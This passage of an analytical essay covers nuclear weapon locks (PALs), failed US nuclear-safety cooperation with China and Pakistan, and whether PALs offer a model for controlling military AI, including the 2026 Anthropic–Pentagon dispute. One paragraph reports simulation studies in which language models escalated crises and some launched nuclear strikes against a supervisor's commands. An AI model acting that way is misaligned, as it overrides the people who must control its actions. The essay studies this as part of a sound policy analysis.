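These weaknesses were a good argument for cooperation, and the Chinese scientists told Hecker that they were particularly interested in making weapons inherently safer. He recommended weapon safety as one of four initial areas of cooperation, but the State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Most officials in Washington worried about espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea.

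The program went ahead within those limits. Its main achievement was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of ways to guard and track nuclear material. The Los Alamos scientists hoped this work would build enough trust to return to weapon safety later, but they never had the chance.

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had details of the W88, a warhead for the Trident II missile. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen American warhead designs. According to Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, the committee also accused China of using the laboratory program to gather intelligence, and independent experts disputed its charges. The Chinese weapons laboratories then broke off contact.

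A separate panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reached a more careful judgment. It found that China had obtained classified information through espionage, including basic facts about the W88, and had probably used it to guide its own designs instead of copying American ones. But the panel pointed out that scientific contacts could be valuable for the safety and control of weapons, and it did not treat the espionage as a reason to end the exchanges. The Americans had been collecting information too. Of the five people who went to Lop Nur from the United States in 1990, three had ties to intelligence analysis.

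Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex under President George W. Bush, tried to restart the program in 2003. Qian wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". Brooks could get officials in Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". Qian insisted on both, because the Cox report had hurt him and other Chinese scientists personally. Many people in China had come to believe that the country's celebrated weapon designers owed their success to spies. The next administration would not sign such a letter either.

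Hecker believes ending the cooperation was a mistake. He had championed the program, so he has a stake in this view, but later events partly support him. China improved its weapons without American help, and claimed to have demonstrated insensitive high explosive in its last nuclear test, in July 1996. It also kept working with Russia's weapons laboratories, though as far as Hecker can tell from Russian publications, that work has focused more on weapons science than on safety and security. Ending the cooperation therefore did little to hold back China's designers, and the United States lost a chance to influence how safe their weapons were.

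Unofficial contacts have continued. Stanford researchers worked with Chinese specialists on nuclear terrorism and North Korea until the pandemic interrupted their meetings in 2020. In July 2026 NTI and two Chinese organizations held a dialogue on nuclear security at a training center outside Beijing. The American and Chinese governments had opened the center together ten years earlier, but NTI says that rivalry between the two countries has since "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security.

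### Pakistan and the "kill switch"

American officials debated helping Pakistan at least twice, after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Many government nuclear experts wanted to offer PALs because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the world's most vulnerable to terrorists. The Bush administration decided against this but set up a secret program to help Pakistan guard its weapons in other ways.

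The program cost almost $100 million over six years. The money went toward equipment, training for Pakistani personnel in the United States, and a training center in Pakistan that was still far from ready in late 2007, according to Reuters' *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms*. The Stimson Center describes the aid as an attempt to repeat the success of the Nunn-Lugar program. The aid was much smaller than Nunn-Lugar and made up only about one percent of American aid to Pakistan in those years, according to *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*.

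The New York Times revealed the program in November 2007, after holding the story for three years, according to CJR's *The Times's Three-Year Silence* (2007). By then the future of Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, was in doubt. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) summarizes the Times report, which described a debate in Washington over whether the government had done enough and whether Pakistan's refusal to reveal important details of its arsenal had made the program less effective. Americans could pay for training and equipment without knowing much about the warheads, but they could not have fitted a lock without that knowledge.

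The State Department and other agencies held that sharing PALs with Pakistan would violate both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law, but the government's atomic scientists disagreed. The agencies' treaty argument was stronger for Pakistan than it had been for China. Because Pakistan first tested a weapon in 1998, the treaty counts it as a country without nuclear weapons and bars the United States from helping it "in any way" to make or acquire them.

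Supporters of sharing could argue that a lock doesn't help anyone make a bomb and only makes an existing one harder to use without permission. This argument is reasonable for a simple lock that fits over an external socket, but weaker for a modern PAL, which designers build into the warhead's circuits. To advise on a modern PAL, American engineers would probably have had to discuss the design of Pakistani weapons that were still in production, and it would have been hard to separate that advice from help in making the weapons. The American government could fund guards and fences because they did not involve the warhead.

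Pakistani officials suspected that American technology might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their weapons. No evidence has come to light that anyone in Washington planned this, but the suspicion was understandable, because a country that builds nuclear weapons to avoid depending on others will not want a foreign part inside them that it cannot fully inspect. Even if the lawyers had approved the transfer, Pakistan might well have refused it.

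### Does trust between engineers explain the pattern?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argued in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that the requirements for sharing a device depend on how complex it is. Engineers can copy a simple device from a description, but a complex one also depends on practical knowledge that is hard to write down. To share it, engineers on each side have to work together closely, which they can do only if they already trust one another.

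Ding's theory fits the Soviet case well. McNaughton could describe an early PAL in a speech because it was simple, and Soviet engineers did not have to trust American ones. The theory also helps explain Pakistan's fear of a kill switch. Pakistani engineers could have taken a simple lock apart, or built their own from a description, but they might have missed a kill switch in a complicated American device. In Russia, the laboratories started with basic science and moved on to more sensitive work, much as Ding would expect.

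China is a harder case for Ding. Its weapons scientists had been in touch with Los Alamos since about 1980, longer than the Russians had, and by 1994 laboratory staff on both sides wanted to work on weapon safety. The State Department stopped them. Ding could answer that long contact is not the same as trust, and Hecker's colleagues did think they needed more trust before they could discuss weapon safety. But he would need a way to measure trust apart from the result, or any refusal could serve as proof that there was too little of it.

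In most of these cases, governments made the decision before trust among engineers could matter much. Nixon decided to help France when the two countries' weapons engineers had little recent experience working together, and secrecy rules then limited the talks to principles. In the debate over Pakistan, it was the scientists who favored sharing. The Cox report later destroyed the trust between American and Chinese scientists, so trust also depended on politics.

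A country must also want PALs. Britain has had the closest relationship with the American laboratories, and the two countries routinely exchange weapon designs. Yet Britain has no PALs on its submarine missiles, because they could make the letters of last resort useless. Russia, by contrast, had an urgent reason to accept help in the 1990s because its laboratories were desperately short of money.

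Ding claims only that trust is necessary, and none of these cases contradicts that. The United States is not known to have shared a complex lock with a country whose engineers it distrusted. But it is also not known to have given a complete modern PAL to Russia or France, so there is no clear success to compare with the refusals. The evidence better supports a weaker version of the theory, in which law and politics determine whether engineers may talk, and trust affects how much they can achieve once they do.

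Publishing the basic principles would avoid much of this difficulty for simple locks. Lewis recalls that a friend proposed something similar in 1999, arguing that that year's military coup in Pakistan showed the need to declassify basic information about PALs. Pakistan could then have built its own locks without letting American engineers near its warheads or worrying about a kill switch.

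## Is the permissive action link a useful model for military AI?

Jason Matheny, who became president of RAND in 2022, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". Ding considered the idea in his article on sharing nuclear safety technology. Matheny had earlier served on the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission recommended in its 2021 final report that the United States publicly affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

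Other writers use nuclear history for different purposes. A January 2025 RAND commentary cites PALs in discussing how far to cooperate with China on AI safety. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want AI researchers to take a leading part in arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI.

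Wiesner's question about what a lock should accomplish also applies to military AI. An AI version of the PAL might be a lock on use, a safety feature built into the system, or a safety method that rivals could share. Sandia kept its locks separate from its safety switches because they did different jobs, so the success of PALs is little evidence of whether built-in safety would work for AI.

### A lock on use

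A lock is easiest to imagine where AI controls a physical weapon. Armed drones are as easy to count as bombs, and engineers could keep a drone's warhead from arming until someone entered a code, regardless of what software flew the drone.

Some experiments suggest why a government might want weapons locked with a code that an AI model does not have. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, Xu and colleagues found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Both studies were simulations, and developers have since released more capable models, so the results cannot show how often a current system would do this in a real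 crisis. But a model without the code could not launch a locked weapon, however badly it reasoned.

The comparison becomes weaker once someone has entered the code. A nuclear weapon arms once, for a target that people have chosen. An autonomous drone may go on choosing what to do for hours. If it made one decision a second during a six-hour patrol, it would make

6 × 3,600 = 21,600 decisions.

Requiring a code for each decision would remove most of the reason for using an autonomous system. If one code covered the whole patrol, a commander would be approving thousands of decisions in advance. A code for each attack would be a reasonable compromise, but only if the person entering it had time to check the target. Without that time, a correctly entered code would not be evidence that anyone had thought about the attack before approving it.

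The model itself is even harder to lock. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal responsibility, points out that AI systems have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. Custodians could change a bomb's code after a crew had seen it, but a new code on a model would not lock copies made while it was unlocked. Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct equivalent to the release of a model's weights, the numbers a developer produces by training it.

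Computer chips are more like warheads in this respect, because they are physical objects and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Several works that Hatz reviewed therefore propose controlling chips instead of software. Such controls could limit who trains or runs a powerful model, but the chips also have many civilian uses, so a lock on them would not distinguish a military order from ordinary work.

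A lock also checks only whether someone has authority, not whether the order is wise. This was acceptable for nuclear weapons, which do not choose their targets or advise the President, but military AI may do both. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon program to connect military sensors and commanders, in which AI would analyze incoming information and speed up decisions. The program also aims to integrate nuclear command and control. If such a system mistakenly reported an attack, a president might respond by ordering a nuclear strike, and the locks would open because the order was genuine.

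The commission's rule about human authorization would not prevent this either, since a human would have given the order. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports broad agreement that humans should oversee nuclear decisions, but says governments still need to clarify how this would work in different parts of the nuclear system. A PAL is a precise answer for one part, the release of the weapon. It may be harder to decide how much a commander should rely on a machine's account of what is happening.

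### Safety built into the system

Nuclear engineers had an exact limit to meet, a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield in an accident. Failure is much harder to define for a system that identifies targets. If it attacks a truck carrying both soldiers and civilians, people may disagree about whether the attack was a mistake even when they know all the facts.

The engineers could also rely on known physics, since the parts they heated in a test would behave much the same way in a real fire. Fujimoto and Benz make a similar point about arms control. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, but a treaty banned only one of them, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Experts on both sides could check such a measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm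 before it does. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

AI does have one advantage, which is that tests need not destroy anything. Nobody could set off three million weapons, but a developer can run a model three million times. If each simulated mission took one minute, 1,000 copies could finish in

3,000,000 / (60 × 1,000) = 50 hours.

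Three million runs without a dangerous failure would give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below one in a million, but only for situations like those in the test. Suppose that one percent of real missions were unlike anything the testers had simulated, and that the model failed dangerously in one percent of those. The overall failure rate would be at least

0.01 × 0.01 = 1/10,000,

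a hundred times the nuclear limit. Stan Spray's group at Sandia had the same problem with accidents that nobody had thought to simulate, but an enemy makes it worse, because he will look for situations that confuse the system.

Copies of a model also tend to fail together. If 1,000 drones each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of misreading a scene, on average one would misread it. If they all ran the same model and received the same misleading picture, they might all misread it at once. A second copy of a model is therefore a poor check on the first, unlike Sandia's second strong link, which responded to something different from the first link.

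Spray's approach of relying on a few simple, predictable parts is more useful for AI than the numerical limits. Engineers could give an autonomous weapon a simple switch, separate from the AI, that kept the warhead from arming outside a chosen area or after a set time. They could test the switch thoroughly without understanding the model. The switch would limit how far an error could spread, but it would not stop the weapon from choosing the wrong target inside the area. It would not help with an AI system that only gives advice, because there would be no warhead to disconnect.

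Hatz also describes proposals to make developers show that certain risks are below a set limit, as regulators require for nuclear power. The 1990 House panel wanted the same burden of proof for nuclear weapons. The principle would work for AI even without a one-in-a-million standard, because officials could refuse to approve a system whose developer had no convincing evidence. This would probably keep some useful systems out of service.

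### Sharing safety methods with rivals

A PAL does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas many methods for making AI safer also make it more useful, which is the main difficulty with sharing them. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This can make a model less likely to do harm, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, and a government could use it to instill its own ideology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the same example and adds that tests of whether a model could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons involve sensitive security information.

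RAND gives two more examples. A test of a model's hacking ability could help someone train a better hacker, and research on how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs. RAND therefore suggests that American officials avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might learn more about incident reporting than it taught, since all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required it in some form.

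RAND also considers the objection that China's researchers will discover most of the same methods anyway. It replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up sharply. This is a fair reason to protect methods that improve a model's abilities, but a weaker one for withholding a method that mainly prevents accidents, because the United States would also suffer if a Chinese military system failed in a crisis.

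Even a method that only improves safety might encourage a rival to take more risks. RAND compares this to giving a driver better "seatbelts and brakes", and American officials had the same worry about locks for Pakistan. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The effect is plausible, but it applies to domestic safety research too, and few people would conclude that countries should leave their own weapons unsafe.

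RAND recommends starting talks now, because it thinks that earlier contact between experts made cooperation with the Soviet Union possible and that a lack of contact impeded cooperation with China. The Chinese case doesn't support this well, because the State Department ruled out work on weapon safety despite more than a decade of contact between scientists. Contact may still be worthwhile, but it will not overcome a political decision against sharing.

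McNaughton's 1962 speech, which described the locks without revealing their design, is a better precedent than any exchange of hardware. Fujimoto and Benz likewise discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits on weapons. For example, an American official could announce that certain autonomous weapons have a separate switch restricting where they can arm. But a rival could not easily check such a statement, and nobody in Moscow could check McNaughton's either.

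### A supplier's limits and the Pentagon

Kennedy imposed permissive action links over the objections of his armed services. When a private supplier tried to limit how the Pentagon could use its AI in 2026, the President sided with the Pentagon.

The supplier was Anthropic. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon knew of these limits when it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those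 on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

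Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree and said he would otherwise declare it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

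The Pentagon gave its technical reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

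The last point is the Pentagon's best practical argument. An officer who had to phone a company during a battle would be much like the troops Lemnitzer had imagined waiting for a code, and the company would be outside his chain of command. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms, and the call would have been a way to relax those terms.

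The fear of sabotage had much less support. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government backed away from its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Pakistan had similarly feared a hidden "kill switch" in American locks. A buyer may reasonably have this fear about any complex device it cannot fully inspect, but that is a reason to test every supplier's model, whatever the supplier has said in public.

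Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law meant to prevent sabotage by adversaries. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

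On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a separate 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court found "ample support" for the decision and that one of the three judges dissented. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that the secretary's responsibilities included weighing the risks of new technology.

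On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed several earlier rulings that favored the executive branch.

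Unlike a PAL, Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that the company could not enforce technically. A PAL stops people who lack the President's authority, whereas Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses even if the President approved them. Kennedy had good reason to want PALs because they strengthened his control over his own forces, but a president has much less reason to welcome a limit on his own orders.

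The Pentagon therefore had a serious argument that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the country fights. Anthropic could answer that it was declining to sell a product for a use it considered unsafe, and that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. These positions are compatible, and the lawsuits are mostly about whether the government could punish Anthropic after the two sides failed to agree.

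The weapons laboratories had faced a milder version of this problem. When Sandia's managers recommended limits on alert aircraft in 1974, they too were telling the military not to use a product in a certain way yet. But the laboratories worked for a government agency, and the Pentagon's 1960 directive required that agency to approve the rules for handling weapons in peacetime. An engineer's warning could therefore become a binding rule without giving a private company power over the armed forces. Anthropic dealt with the Pentagon without a comparable agency that could turn its warnings into rules.

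### How much of the comparison holds?

The best case for the comparison holds even if AI does not resemble a warhead. Hatz argues that nuclear history can provide useful concepts and warnings about approaches that will fail, and can make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The armed services came to value PALs because the locks made weapons easier to disperse, which suggests how a reluctant military might come to accept a control. Commanders might likewise accept a lock on autonomous weapons if it persuaded political leaders to let them deploy the weapons more widely, though that would not necessarily improve safety.

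The locks' history also supports part of Fujimoto and Benz's argument about researchers. Cotter and Smith had a working device to show officials before Kennedy asked for one. AI researchers who want to influence military policy would probably have more success with a tested switch than with a statement of principles. But the nuclear engineers also had support from a president and a congressional committee who wanted what they had built, and research alone would not give AI researchers that political support.

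The best argument against the comparison is that it draws attention to the wrong danger. PALs are meant to stop people from using a weapon without permission. Much of the concern about military AI, including Anthropic's, is about authorized use, when the system is unreliable or the use itself is objectionable. A government could put a perfect code on every autonomous weapon and still have these problems. The codes might even make officials feel safe enough to deploy the weapons sooner.

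The speed of AI development is another objection. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI may change substantially during a single negotiation. The United States took about fourteen years to put locks of some kind on its weapons in Europe. A control designed for one AI model could become obsolete in much less time, although a lock on the weapon that the model operates might not.

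The permissive action link (PAL) is a more useful model for armed drones and other AI-controlled weapons than for AI systems that analyze information or give advice, which have no single point at which a lock could stop the harm. On a weapon, a coded lock could prevent unauthorized use, and a separate switch could limit some accidents. Calling either device a "PAL for AI" is misleading, because both would control the weapon without changing the AI's judgment.
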